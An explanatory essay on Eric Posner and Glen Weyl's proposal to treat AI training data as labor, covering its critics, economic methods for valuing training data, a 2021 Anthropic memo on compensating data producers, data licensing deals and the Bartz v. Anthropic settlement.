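# Eric Posner's Data-as-Labor Idea in the Debate over AI Training Data

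## The 2018 proposal to treat data as labor, and its return after ChatGPT

Data as labor is the view that people who produce the data used to build artificial intelligence are workers, that companies should pay them for it, and that they should be able to bargain over the terms. Its best-known statement is the fifth chapter of *Radical Markets* (2018), by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl. Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, later wrote *How Antitrust Failed Workers*. Weyl, an economist, was then a researcher at Microsoft. They mostly had in mind users of social media and search engines. The idea returned after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, this time with novelists, illustrators and journalists among those with an obvious claim to payment.

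Training data is the text, images, sound and other records from which an AI model learns. A monopsony is a market in which one buyer, or a few, can hold down the price paid to many sellers. The marginal value of a contribution is how much worse a model would be without it, measured in money or performance. This can be tiny even when the whole collection is very valuable. Fair use is the US copyright doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without permission or payment, and whether it covers AI training is the main legal question facing writers and artists.

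### The argument of chapter 5

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), a five-page paper for the American Economic Association, is closely related to the chapter and sets out several steps of their shared argument more compactly than the book. Its five authors include Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier but not Posner, so its wording should not be attributed to him.

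The argument starts from the fact that machine learning depends on human examples. According to Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, early AI systems mostly failed because they relied too heavily on rules that engineers wrote by hand. Newer systems learn patterns from examples that people produced by doing a task, such as translating a sentence or saying what is in a photograph.

Users provide much of the data used to train AI in exchange for free services. Early internet companies sought users before they had much of a business model, and the free-software movement encouraged people to expect online services at no charge. Google and then Facebook found that they could fund such services with advertising targeted using user data. People got used to this exchange, and its terms stayed the same when the data became valuable for AI. Few users knew that anything had changed. In *On cultural monopsonies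 and data-as-labor*, a short post on his own website, Posner complained that a huge number of contributors to AI go unpaid "except roughly in kind". He thought this slowed the technology down and moved wealth from ordinary people to technology companies.

Posner and Weyl write that the big platforms, as the few buyers of data, have monopsony power that "may be" holding the wage for data at zero, or more precisely at the value of the services that users get in return. A single user cannot raise that wage because she cannot credibly threaten to take her data away. Posner and Weyl cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. Drawing on the economic historian Robert Allen, they note that British wages hardly rose in the early years of industrialization although technology was improving, and that wages and productivity both picked up once unions could stand up to employers. They acknowledge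 that many other things were happening at the time.

Direct evidence of monopsony in data is more limited. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues point to an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money. Arindrajit Dube and his coauthors randomly varied the pay and found an elasticity of labor supply well below one, which means that a 10 percent pay cut would reduce the amount of work people offer to do by much less than 10 percent. In a Microsoft program that rewards Bing searches with loyalty points, the estimated response among active users was even smaller.

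In the textbook model, a monopsonist facing a supply elasticity of ε maximizes its profit by paying ε/(1 + ε) times what the last unit of work is worth to it. At an elasticity of 0.5 that is a third of the work's value, and at 0.1 it is one-eleventh. Low elasticities therefore fit the claim that platforms could greatly underpay people. They fit the claim about lost output much less well, because people who barely respond to pay would not supply much more data if they were paid properly. At a constant elasticity of 0.1, raising pay elevenfold would increase the quantity by about 27 percent.

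The case for lost output therefore depends mainly on the quality of the data. Free data is mostly about consumption, since people produce it while they shop and scroll. Data about skilled work is scarcer, because skilled workers expect pay and their employers guard the records. AI companies instead hire labelers who have little context, or get free feedback from users, as reCAPTCHA does by having visitors label images as a security check. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues regard these as workarounds to avoid paying the people best placed to supply good data. That is plausible, but they don't measure how much better the paid-for data would be. Posner and Weyl also worried about the people producing the data. In a line that Morozov quotes in *Critique of Neofeudal Reason*, they wrote that "techno-feudalism" stunts personal development much as the older feudalism stunted education.

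The economics paper contrasts data as labor with data as capital, the view that data is a by-product of using services and belongs to the firms that collect it.

| | Data as capital | Data as labor |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Firms own what they collect | Individuals own what they produce |
| Incentives | Profits from data encourage entrepreneurs to innovate | Pay encourages ordinary people to supply more and better data |
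| Future of work | AI displaces workers, and a universal basic income supports them | AI creates a new class of paid data work |
| Self-esteem | People find it outside work | People find it in data work, as "digital dignity" |
| Social contract | Free services in return for free data | Large institutions check the platforms' power and make a real market possible |

The paper concedes that the contrast is too stark. AI systems also depend on computing power, programmers and entrepreneurs, firms have to record and organize what users do, and nobody has measured what share each input ought to earn. But the paper argues that the users' share is probably not negligible. Extra data soon stops helping with any fixed question, but more data has let machine learning take on harder tasks, including some it could not even begin with less, so the returns to data may fall slowly or even rise. This applies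 to data in bulk, and one person's data could still be worth almost nothing. Weyl nonetheless estimated about $1,000 a year for each social media user, according to BigDATAwire's *Momentum Builds for a 'Data Labor Movement'* (2018), when methods of pricing single contributions were still experimental.

Competition might raise the price of data, since companies that trail Google and Facebook in collecting it could pay users in order to catch up. Posner made the same point to the *New York Times*, in remarks relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said other companies could enter the market and say "we will pay you for this data". Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues name Microsoft among the firms that might gain, and also among those that now profit from free data. Lanier and Weyl both worked at Microsoft.

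Another remedy is the data union, an organization that bargains with AI companies on behalf of many data producers. Posner and Weyl would also have it certify the quality of its members' data and help them develop careers. The remaining remedy is regulation. European privacy law had already shifted some control over data to users, but labor law would have to adapt to work that people do while amusing themselves. In *Should we treat data as labor*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Lanier and Weyl wondered how a "minimum data wage" would operate when people enjoy the work. The economics paper concludes that competition, unions and regulation would all have to operate together.

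On April 20, 2018, Posner and Weyl published an op-ed on the proposal in the *Wall Street Journal*. The Cambridge Analytica scandal had just shown how data collected from Facebook for academic purposes could be used to profile voters, and Posner (2018), in *Data as labor, and the Cambridge Analytica Scandal*, said the op-ed drew out their model's implications for privacy. Not all economists were persuaded. The Digitopoly blog post *It is far from clear that requiring payments for data makes sense* (2018) granted that people have little real choice about services they cannot do without, but doubted that payment was the answer. It also noted that Posner and Weyl knew users already receive a payment of sorts in the form of services. They and such critics disagree about whether those services are fair payment for the data, which cannot be settled without knowing what the data is worth.

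### Who brought the idea back

Lanier's book *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) had already attacked an online culture in which users neither receive money for their data nor pay for the services they use, and the 2018 economics paper credits him with the idea of treating data as labor. He, Weyl and the RadicalxChange foundation have since used the term "data dignity" for the claim that data producers deserve pay and a say. Before ChatGPT, this was largely a campaign about personal data. In *Data As Labor*, Gardels described Weyl and Matt Prewitt of RadicalxChange promoting cooperatives that would sell or lease their members' data to companies like Facebook and Google.

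In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Lanier (2023) wrote an essay for the magazine *Tablet* that focused much more on artists. He regards generative AI as a way of mashing up human work, and saw no reason to hide which artists were the main sources of a synthetic picture. He asked why people should not become "proud, recognized, and wealthy" by providing better examples. The essay names neither Posner nor Weyl. A talk later that year, UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), proposed using software to calculate which inputs had most influenced a given result. This would measure a person's contribution to a single result instead of to the whole model, and an illustrator who contributes almost nothing to the model may contribute a good deal to one picture in her style. A July 2026 column on TechCentral.ie reports that Lanier still argues for an economy that pays the people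 the data comes from.

Computer scientists took up the cause separately. In *The Dimensions of Data Labor*, Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023) define data labor as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". This covers any activity that creates or improves data that then helps somebody make money, including labeling images for pay, clicking on a search result, and writing a news article that ends up in a scraped dataset. The paper cites *Radical Markets* for the weak position of data producers and for the idea of data unions, but its starting point is the 2018 economics paper. *A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI*, a summary for general readers by Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023), mentions the economics paper but not *Radical Markets*.

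A definition this wide needs subdividing, and Li and colleagues do it along six dimensions:

- legibility, or whether people know that a system is capturing their activity
- end-use awareness, or whether they know what the data is for
- collaboration, or whether they produce it together with others
- openness, or whether anyone can use the result
- replaceability, or whether other people could supply the same thing
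- livelihood overlap, or whether the activity is also how they earn a living

Data producers have more bargaining power when they are harder to replace. Someone who writes in a language that the training data barely covers can ask for more, as a translator of a rare language can. Claims are also more urgent when AI overlaps more with a person's livelihood, and the authors would often put first the people whose whole careers it disrupts. The authors place less emphasis on money than Posner and Weyl did. Since the value of a single data point is largely speculative, they suggest that some data producers might do better to seek a voice in how companies build AI.

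Posner himself has written about AI and work without returning to the proposal. In his April 2024 Project Syndicate column, *The Future of Work in the AI Era*, which Diplomatic Courier reprinted, he considers what would happen if AI became better than people at most jobs. He thinks sharing the proceeds would be the easier problem, because there would be so much to share and the displaced workers would include many educated, politically active people. He worries more about self-esteem, since unemployment is associated with depression, alcoholism and early death even after researchers control for income.

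Posner finds no promising solution. He argues that a tax on AI would have to be enormous to have any effect. The economist David Autor had proposed steering AI toward uses that complement workers, but Posner replies that the same application usually helps some workers and displaces others, so a subsidy could destroy as many jobs as it saved. He also argues that protected jobs would lose their dignity, and doubts that anyone would take much pride in making buggy whips today if the government had preserved those jobs.

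Posner's column never mentions paying people for data, although the dignity people could gain from data work was one of the main attractions of data as labor in 2018. He may have dropped the idea, or the column may have been too short to include it. His buggy-whip argument would not apply to people whose data improves the AI system, because their work is useful. But if a person's data adds almost nothing, the wage is effectively charity, and by Posner's own reasoning people would recognize that. No later statement by him on paying for data has turned up.

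### Are users workers?

The philosopher Julian Jonker closely examines the central claim in *Is Data Labor?* (2024), an article on which Posner gave him comments. Jonker distinguishes two ways of deciding what counts as labor, which give different answers about whether users are performing it.

One is the everyday or "folk" conception, under which an activity is work when we think it important and effortful enough to take priority over other things and to deserve pay. Jonker imagines an investment analyst who will not come to dinner because she is busy with a video game. Her spouse can fairly object that she is only playing. The objection would fail if she were a professional player practicing the same maneuver, because she would be working. A professor who types keywords into a search engine while researching a paper is working for her university, but few people would say that she is also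 working for the search company. By this standard, most users are not workers. People who label images for money or grade a chatbot's answers are, but they already get paid. Jonker offers this as an explanation of why so many people find data as labor silly, not as a refutation of the idea.

The other conception is based on the reasons the law gives labor special protection. Most people need a steady wage, an employer can usually spare one worker more easily than the worker can spare the job, and an employment contract gives the employer open-ended authority. Jonker argues that users are in a similar position. Nearly everyone online gives up data, and a platform can do without any one person's data but keeps what it has for purposes nobody foresaw. He concludes that the law should treat data much as it treats labor, and that data unions and data strikes deserve serious consideration.

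Jonker puts the marginal value of one user's data at "very close to zero", which supports his case because it explains why a single user's threat to leave has no effect. It also means that users paid at marginal value would receive very little. Suppose that a model built on the data of 100 million people is worth $10 billion, and that removing any one person's data would lower its value by a cent. The average share is $100 per person, but a market that paid each person the marginal value of their data would pay only $1 million in total. A union that could withdraw everyone's data at once might get far more. That pay would come from its members' joint bargaining power, and Weyl's figure of $1,000 a year would have to be defended on that basis.

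Jonker also denies that monopoly is the root problem. He argues that even if many platforms competed for users, none would need to fear losing a single user. But sellers can benefit from competition without being able to threaten any one buyer. A wheat farmer gets the market price because buyers bid against one another. Posner and Weyl make a similar point when they cite the economist John Roemer, who showed that Marx's predictions about exploitation are unlikely to hold where employers compete for workers. Competition cannot raise a price above what the goods are worth to buyers, though, so if Jonker is right about marginal value, rival platforms would still bid almost nothing for a user's data.

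### From users to novelists and illustrators

Jonker mentions the lawsuits that authors and the *New York Times* have brought against AI developers, but he bases his argument on platform users. Parts of that argument also apply to professional writers and artists.

The everyday conception of work is no longer an obstacle, since writing a novel is clearly work. But the novelist works for a publisher and for readers, and as in the example of the professor using a search engine, work for one party does not automatically become work for whoever collects the data it leaves behind. Li and colleagues observe that OpenAI scraped articles by journalists who worked for news organizations. Labor law governs what an employer owes, so it gives those journalists no claim on OpenAI.

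In other ways an author is in a worse position than a user. A Facebook user gets to use Facebook in exchange for her data, but a novelist whose book went into a training set without her consent got no service in return, so the objection that people are already paid in kind does not apply to her. She also cannot unpublish a book the way a user can close an account, and copies of a dataset survive after it is withdrawn. Her threat to withhold her next novel is weak too, because one novel among millions of texts is unlikely to add much value to a large model.

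Monopsony, however, is a poor explanation of why such authors received nothing. Developers copied their work without asking, so there was no asking price for market power to push down. Whether developers may do so depends on copyright, and authors have rights that most users have signed away. Users own the copyright in their posts, as Jonker notes, but platforms' terms of service typically license or even transfer it to the platform. In practice, the distinction between authors and users is less clear. Solow-Niederman (2026), in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, argues that the boundary between privacy law and copyright law is blurring and that companies exploit the confusion.

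A novelist who still holds her rights can refuse to let developers train on her work, unless training is fair use. On September 1, 2026, the US Department of Justice sided with the developers in the litigation against OpenAI. It described training as extraordinarily transformative, according to *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026), and urged the court to reject broad theories of liability. If the courts agree, most authors will have as little bargaining power as users. Otherwise, authors will have a legal right to refuse, which Posner and Weyl's data workers never had. Some publishers and picture agencies have already sold licenses.

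Posner and Weyl feared that people who earn nothing for data will supply poor data. Novelists, however, already had a reason to write well because readers pay them, and unpaid training doesn't weaken that reason until the model's output starts to compete with their books. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) warn in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* that artists with a distinctive style may find it nearly impossible to sell new work once a machine can produce cheap substitutes. An artist's loss need not match the marginal value of her work to the model, since an illustrator could lose her living to a model that would have been just as good without her pictures. A payment equal to what her work added might be very small, and would not compensate her for lost sales. Artists, actors and writers protested against unauthorized training throughout 2026, as Malone and Pasquale (2026) recount in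 *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era*, and at the London Book Fair in March some of them displayed a book called *Don't Steal This Book*, which was blank apart from the names of authors.

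## How to work out what training data is worth

Anyone who wants to pay people for what their data adds has to measure it first, and some researchers have argued that the measuring would use up most of the value. Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez, writing without Posner, answered this objection in a 2026 article, *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*. They concede that the valuation methods proposed so far are impractical, but argue that AI companies already produce the figures needed for a cheap estimate every time they train a model.

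### Pricing one contribution at a time

The obvious way to value a contribution is to train the model with and without it and compare the results. This measures marginal value, which Jonker puts close to zero for a single user, and it undervalues contributions that overlap. Suppose two news agencies hold nearly identical archives, and either archive alone would add $10 million to a model's value. Removing one costs the developer nothing while the other remains, so each archive has a marginal value of zero, although losing both would cost $10 million.

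The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with the overlap by imagining that contributors arrive one at a time and averaging over every possible order. Each agency comes first in half the orders, when it gets credit for $10 million, and second in the other half, when it gets nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore $5 million. In general, contributor i receives

φᵢ = the average, over all orders, of v(S plus i) − v(S)

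where S is the set of contributors who arrived before i, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on their data alone.

These amounts add up to the value of the whole collection, which marginal values generally do not. In the earlier example of 100 million people whose data was worth a cent each at the margin, each person's Shapley value is $100 if their data is interchangeable. The extra $99.99 comes from a judgment about how to divide the total fairly, not from any bargaining power the person has.

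Calculating Shapley values exactly requires training a model on every possible subset of contributors. With 20 contributors, that is just over a million models (2²⁰), and a large language model draws on millions of contributors. Researchers can reduce the work by sampling only some of the orders in which contributors could be added, or by treating a whole collection as one contributor. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) cites a compensation scheme that calculates Shapley values for collections. Somebody still has to divide each collection's payment among the people who made it.

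Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how its error on a chosen test passage would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. The calculation starts from the direction in which the example pushed the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It then corrects for how the parameters interact. A full table of those interactions for a model with 10 billion parameters would have 10²⁰ entries, so researchers use approximations. Even a good approximation only describes the effect of a small change in one example's weight, and the effect of removing everything an author wrote could be quite different.

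Methods that need less computation have worked on smaller problems. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models*, priced human annotators' work by its measured contribution to open-source language models, on tasks such as math problems and medical diagnosis. Sellers earned more, and buyers got more performance per dollar. Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026), in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, tested scores for estimating a dataset's value without training a model on it. They made one family of scores about 35,000 times faster to optimize, which let them show that a popular diversity score in that family predicts performance poorly when optimized to high values. A simpler score predicted performance best. But much of their evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and pricing everything in a language model's training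 data is a far larger job.

An accurate valuation of data may still be a bad price for it. In *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*, Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy argue that Shapley values and with-or-without comparisons both work poorly as payments, because data owners have private costs of collecting and sharing data. For example, two photographs may improve a model equally even if one took a month to get and the other took a second.

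The legal scholar Matthew Sag objects that no reliable technology can trace which works influenced a model's outputs, so payments cannot be based on use. Wührl and colleagues also call attribution for language models "largely unsolved", and add that it requires disclosure of training data, which commercial services do not provide. This is a serious problem for Lanier's plan to credit the main sources of each picture. It matters less for Weyl and Castro Fernandez's proposal, in which payment is for training and does not depend on individual outputs.

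### How much of a model's value comes from data

Their estimate of data's total share relies on scaling laws. A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's performance and the amount of data and computing used to train it. The best known, the Chinchilla law, has the form

L = L∞ + a/m^α + b/d^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, m is the number of parameters, and d is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. The remaining symbols are constants that researchers fit to experiments, and L∞ is the error that would remain however large m and d became. Bilmes and colleagues point out that if the model's size is held fixed, the formula also measures what data is worth. By this measure, each extra token reduces the error by less than the one before, and a token's content makes no difference.

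Weyl and Castro Fernandez combine such estimates with economic theory to get data's share of the value. The choice of theory matters a great deal, as a simple calculation from the Chinchilla formula, which is not their method, illustrates. Economists often credit each input according to how much 1 percent more of it would add. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to m × d, and a developer with plenty of data will choose the m and d that give the lowest error for its computing budget. At that point, 1 percent more parameters and 1 percent more data reduce the error equally, so data seems to deserve half the credit.

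But training on more data also takes more computing. If the computing budget is fixed, extra data means a smaller model. At the best balance between the two, the gain and the loss cancel out, so by this accounting the extra data is worth nothing. The same formula can give a share of one half or zero, depending on who gets credit for the computing.

On the stricter accounting, data's share rises above zero when data is so scarce that the developer has to train on less than it would like. Suppose 1 percent more of both computing and fresh data would improve such a model by 10 points on some scale, and 1 percent more computing alone would improve it by 8. Fresh data then accounts for 2 of the 10 points, or 20 percent. This still leaves out the contribution of the researchers who design the training methods.

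Economists have not settled how to value training data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists estimating data's contribution to production among the field's open research problems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that scaling laws remain largely unpublished for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves through scored attempts at tasks, so outsiders cannot estimate what data contributes at that stage.

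### Dividing the share among sources

A data mixture is the set of proportions in which a developer combines sources of training data, such as news, computer code and social media posts. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe the ideal mixture as the one that gives the lowest error on text held back from training.

Suppose that a developer can train on a fixed number of tokens and has plenty of fresh text from every source. If one more token of journalism would help more than one more token of social media, the developer should swap one for the other, and keep swapping until no swap helps. The last token from every source is then worth the same amount, λ:

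∂V/∂d₁ = ∂V/∂d₂ = … = λ

V is the model's value, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the numbers of tokens from each source. If the developer pays λ for every token, a source's share of the payments equals its share of the training tokens, so the developer can calculate it without retraining the model.

In an invented example, a model is worth $10 billion, 20 percent of that value is due to data, and journalism makes up 5 percent of the training mixture. The data is then worth $2 billion and the journalism $100 million. If data's share in the scaling-law calculation were 50 percent instead, the journalism would be worth $250 million.

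Developers often train more than once on text they rate highly. An article that appears four times takes up four times as much of the mixture as it would if it appeared once, so it earns four times as much per word. Weyl and Castro Fernandez say the mixture measures how much more valuable journalism is than social media comments, and this repetition is presumably how it does so.

Court records support their claim that companies already compare sources. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the Claude models over its use of their books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) lists an Anthropic document called "Valuing Tokens", a financial model for valuing tokens from different sources, and a study of what books add to a model. The court sealed figures in the financial model because they revealed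 "the relative impact of these sources on model performance". Anthropic also planned to account for books as a capital asset, which treats data literally as capital. These documents weaken the claim that sources can't be valued, though the court described some of the sums as "back-of-the-envelope calculations".

The swapping argument fails when a source runs out. Suppose that the developer has used every news article it could get, and that one more token of journalism would be worth three times as much as one more token of anything else. At that rate, journalism's share rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent, and its payment from $100 million to about $273 million. Repeating the articles is a poor substitute for new ones. Bilmes and colleagues discuss a scaling law in which each further pass over the same data adds less. A sensible developer stops when another pass would be worth no more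 than fresh text from elsewhere, so using the mixture to set payments values every pass at the level of the last and least useful one. This could badly undervalue the only good collection in a rare language, which might be a tiny part of the total but the reason the model can use that language at all.

Real mixtures may also be far from the best ones. According to Chen and colleagues, a common default is to sample each source in proportion to its size, and such simple rules often give suboptimal results. Under that default, a forum with ten times as many words as a newspaper would earn ten times as much, regardless of the quality of its posts. More careful developers test mixtures on small models and assume that the results carry over to large ones.

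The best data mixture depends on what the model is for. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the optimum for a given model size, number of tokens and target, so journalism would probably earn less from a coding assistant than from a general chatbot. The total value of the data can also depend on how the developer mixes the sources. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) finds conditions, in a simplified statistical model, under which combining sources makes error fall faster as the amount of data grows. A source that has this effect increases the total value for everyone, but its share of the tokens may not reflect that contribution.

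Prices would change the mixture too. Developers chose their existing mixtures while most of the data was free to them. If journalism cost money and forum posts did not, a developer would add journalism only while the next token was worth its price, so the last tokens from the two sources would no longer be equally valuable. The developer could also cut its bill by shifting the mixture toward free text. Setting aside a fixed percentage of revenue for data would remove that incentive, as long as the developer could not keep the share belonging to unpaid sources. Outsiders would still need to see the mixture, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California kept most of the breakdown for Claude 1, an early model, under seal because of its "obvious competitive import".

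The mixture doesn't show how to divide the $100 million among journalists. An equal split among 50,000 of them would give each $2,000. Paying by the word would reward padding. Bilmes and colleagues found that random ImageNet subsets of the same size performed almost alike, while deliberately chosen ones differed widely. If the same is true of text, size might be a tolerable basis for paying for large, ordinary archives but a bad one for paying specialists.

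Payments to the general public could be very small. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that a 1 percent levy on the value added by India's digital economy would give each resident about 203 rupees a year, and concludes that Posner and Weyl's proposal "founders on the same arithmetic". That figure depends on the 1 percent rate and on paying everyone equally. A scheme based on the mixture would pay much more to people whose work a developer samples heavily, and nothing to people who supplied no data.

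### The 2021 Anthropic memo

Anthropic's staff discussed paying data producers years before Weyl and Castro Fernandez published their article. A memo called "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers" circulated among the company's leaders in summer 2021, months after its founding, and became public as an exhibit in *Bartz*. The US Copyright Office's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* (2025) summarizes the court's ruling, which favored Anthropic on training but not on keeping pirated books. The fullest account of the memo is RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026). It is not a neutral account, since RadicalxChange is an advocacy group that Weyl founded, and the essay thanks him for his feedback.

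The memo describes the problem much as *Radical Markets* does. In the memo's account, large companies use "distributed human labor" to train AI, concentrate the profits, and eventually make that labor obsolete. It predicted that if nothing changed, AI companies would become less popular but keep taking the data, creators would try to restrict access to their work, and governments would crack down, probably on AI in general.

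RadicalxChange proposed in a memo that data producers be paid a fraction of the profits from the models they helped to train. A trained model would be treated as a kind of company in which contributors held equity in proportion to their contributions. The memo called this a sort of "guaranteed basic capital" for the machine age. Companies would grant the equity voluntarily at first, and the practice would become a norm and eventually a legal right. The memo gives no method for measuring each person's contribution.

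RadicalxChange has given two accounts of who wrote the memo. A March 2026 newsletter, *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity*, presents Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the person laying out the framework. The later essay says the author is unknown, and that Amodei, the co-founder Chris Olah and the researcher Andy Jones wrote notes in the margins. Weyl and Castro Fernandez refer more loosely to documents from Olah and Amodei. The later essay's account is probably safer because it is more specific about who did what.

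Both accounts report that Amodei expected trouble. In a marginal note, he wrote that things might settle into such an arrangement eventually, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony", and that the hope was to avoid that by proposing it at the start. The newsletter also quotes his worry about "collective action problems or blunt government action". Jones compared the situation to farming and forestry, where many people supply an essential input and the structure of the market stops any single buyer from taking all the value. RadicalxChange attributes the collective action problem to competition, because a company that pays for data is at a disadvantage to rivals that train on the same material for free. Its preferred remedy is a legal exemption that would let creators negotiate jointly.

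Neither account mentions a citation of Posner and Weyl. The newsletter says that Amodei arrived at the idea "independently" but offers no evidence, and *Radical Markets* had been out for three years. RadicalxChange also had a reason to present the idea as independent, since it wanted to show that a leading AI company had validated its thesis.

Equity has a clear advantage over a share of profits because AI companies have depended heavily on investors who expect future earnings. A contributor with a share of current profits might receive nothing for years while the company's value rose sharply. But equity is easy to sell. RadicalxChange opposes giving the public's stake in AI directly to individuals, because well-placed buyers quickly bought up the shares that Russia distributed to its citizens in the 1990s. Writers who needed money might sell their stakes in a model just as quickly, unless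 a data union or trust held the shares for them.

According to RadicalxChange, no AI company has built or publicly proposed contributor equity in the five years since the memo. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* comes closest. In a scenario with 5 percent unemployment, it would make more people eligible for existing capital accounts and let those accounts hold more than index funds. The current restriction to index funds rules out a stake in AI companies. People would not qualify by supplying data, so nobody would have to work out what their data was worth.

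## Who has been paid for training data

Posner and Weyl hoped that people who produce data would bargain for regular pay with the help of unions. AI companies have since bought a good deal of training data, but mostly from other companies, such as newspaper groups, picture agencies, academic publishers and social media platforms. Some of the money has reached the people who wrote the articles or took the pictures, but apparently most of it has not. Nobody can work out the exact share because so many of the contracts are secret.

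### What the public deals show

Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, compiled 73 data deals from public disclosures and filings. News makes up 26 of the deals, and OpenAI is the buyer in 24. Only 16 have a public price, totaling $677.3 million. Six mention sharing revenue with contributors, but only one of these has a figure, $2,500 a book. Jia, Oala and colleagues credit the idea of data as labor to Lanier and Weyl, citing *Radical Markets*.

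The total is rough because it counts one year of Reddit's annual fee from Google but five years of News Corp's contract with OpenAI, which at $250 million is more than a third of the sum. Four of the 73 entries are lawsuits. At least two of the six revenue-sharing deals pay news publishers, which may not pass any of the money on to reporters. Jia and colleagues warn that their list leans toward large, English-language and American deals.

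*The Economics of AI Training Data*, a smaller survey from October 2025, does not cite Posner and Weyl. It counts 7 of 24 major deals as paying the original creators. Its claim that the other 17 pay only intermediaries is too strong, because its own list marks nine deals as paying creators nothing and several of the others as partial, unclear or not applicable, including the takeover of a software company.

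The survey also sorts the market by how buyers pay:

| Pricing type | What the buyer gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit | A book, a song or a minute of video | $5,000 a book, €0.30 to €2 a song, $1 to $4 a minute |
| Aggregate license | Access to a whole collection for a set period | News Corp and OpenAI, more than $250 million over five years |
| Service | Labeling, cleaning or checking of existing data | Scale AI's annotation platform |
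| Commission | New data made to order | Mercor's work by experts |
| Implicit exchange | Rights to users' data in return for a free service | Social media terms of service |

Free public collections such as Common Crawl compete with paid sources and help keep prices down. People still commonly give up their data in exchange for free services, the arrangement Posner and Weyl criticized in 2018. Creators are most likely to be paid directly when the buyer pays per unit or commissions the work. Most large deals are aggregate licenses, in which the buyer pays whoever holds the collection.

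Local newspapers and individual creators are "effectively absent" from the licensing market, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026). Even publishers with deals negotiate without knowing how often AI companies use their work or what it earns. The deals also did not protect them from losing readers. At first, chatbots sent more visitors to publishers with deals than to those without, but that advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025.

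### Reddit, Shutterstock and HarperCollins

Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, and the users get none of it. They gave Reddit a broad license when they accepted its terms of service. Sag points out that this license is not exclusive, so Reddit could never sue an AI company for infringing copyright in the posts. He thinks Reddit mainly sells access. Google gets a feed that doesn't break whenever the website changes, and it avoids the risk of being sued for breaching the site's terms.

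This deal is a nearly pure case of data as capital. Sharing the money would not do much for users, since $60 million a year divided equally among 100 million people is 60 cents each. That is far below Weyl's estimate of $1,000 a year for each social media user, though Google is not Reddit's only customer and people use other sites too.

Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, shares some of its AI revenue through a Contributor Fund for the people whose pictures it licenses. Jia and colleagues list its licenses to Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI at $25 million to $50 million each. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) compare such schemes to the way streaming services divide a pool of revenue among musicians. Jia and colleagues, however, classify the Shutterstock deals as involving no revenue sharing, while *The Economics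 of AI Training Data* lists the pay as partial. "Partial" is probably right, but neither source gives the amounts the fund has paid. For scale, a rival agency, Freepik, licensed about 200 million images for roughly $6 million, or 3 cents each. At that price, a photographer with 1,000 pictures would earn $30 even if the agency kept nothing.

Book authors have done better than Reddit's users. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay the publisher HarperCollins $5,000 per nonfiction title, with half going to the author. The license also limits how much of a book the model may reproduce word for word. Unlike Reddit's users, the authors apparently had not already licensed their work for almost any purpose, which would explain why they got half.

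The French newspaper *Le Monde* gives its journalists 25 percent of its revenue from licenses to OpenAI and Perplexity. *The Economics of AI Training Data* attributes this to their union's leverage. Of these deals, this one most resembles the data union that Posner and Weyl proposed, although the journalists bargained with their employer rather than with the AI companies.

### Paid data work

The 2018 economics paper predicted that AI would create a new class of paid data work, and to some extent it has. Annotators label and clean data through platforms such as Scale AI. Mercor recruits specialists to produce training examples in their own fields, and by September 2025 its revenue was running at about $450 million a year. The AI company typically pays an hourly rate for the expert plus a markup for the platform, which coordinates the work and checks its quality. The survey gives no hourly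 rates, so it is hard to say how well these jobs pay.

This hourly work is labor even by Jonker's everyday standard, but it is organized by platforms rather than by the unions described in the 2018 proposal. The platforms charge for certifying the quality of the data. An hourly rate also gives workers no continuing claim on a model that keeps using the data.

### The *Bartz* settlement

The largest payment to authors so far came from a lawsuit over piracy. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training chatbots on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before deductions for more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors and publishers had claimed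 about 91 percent of the books by the time another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on July 20, 2026. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that she rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high. Veltman's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) found that some authors still thought the payout was small compensation for the continuing threat from AI.

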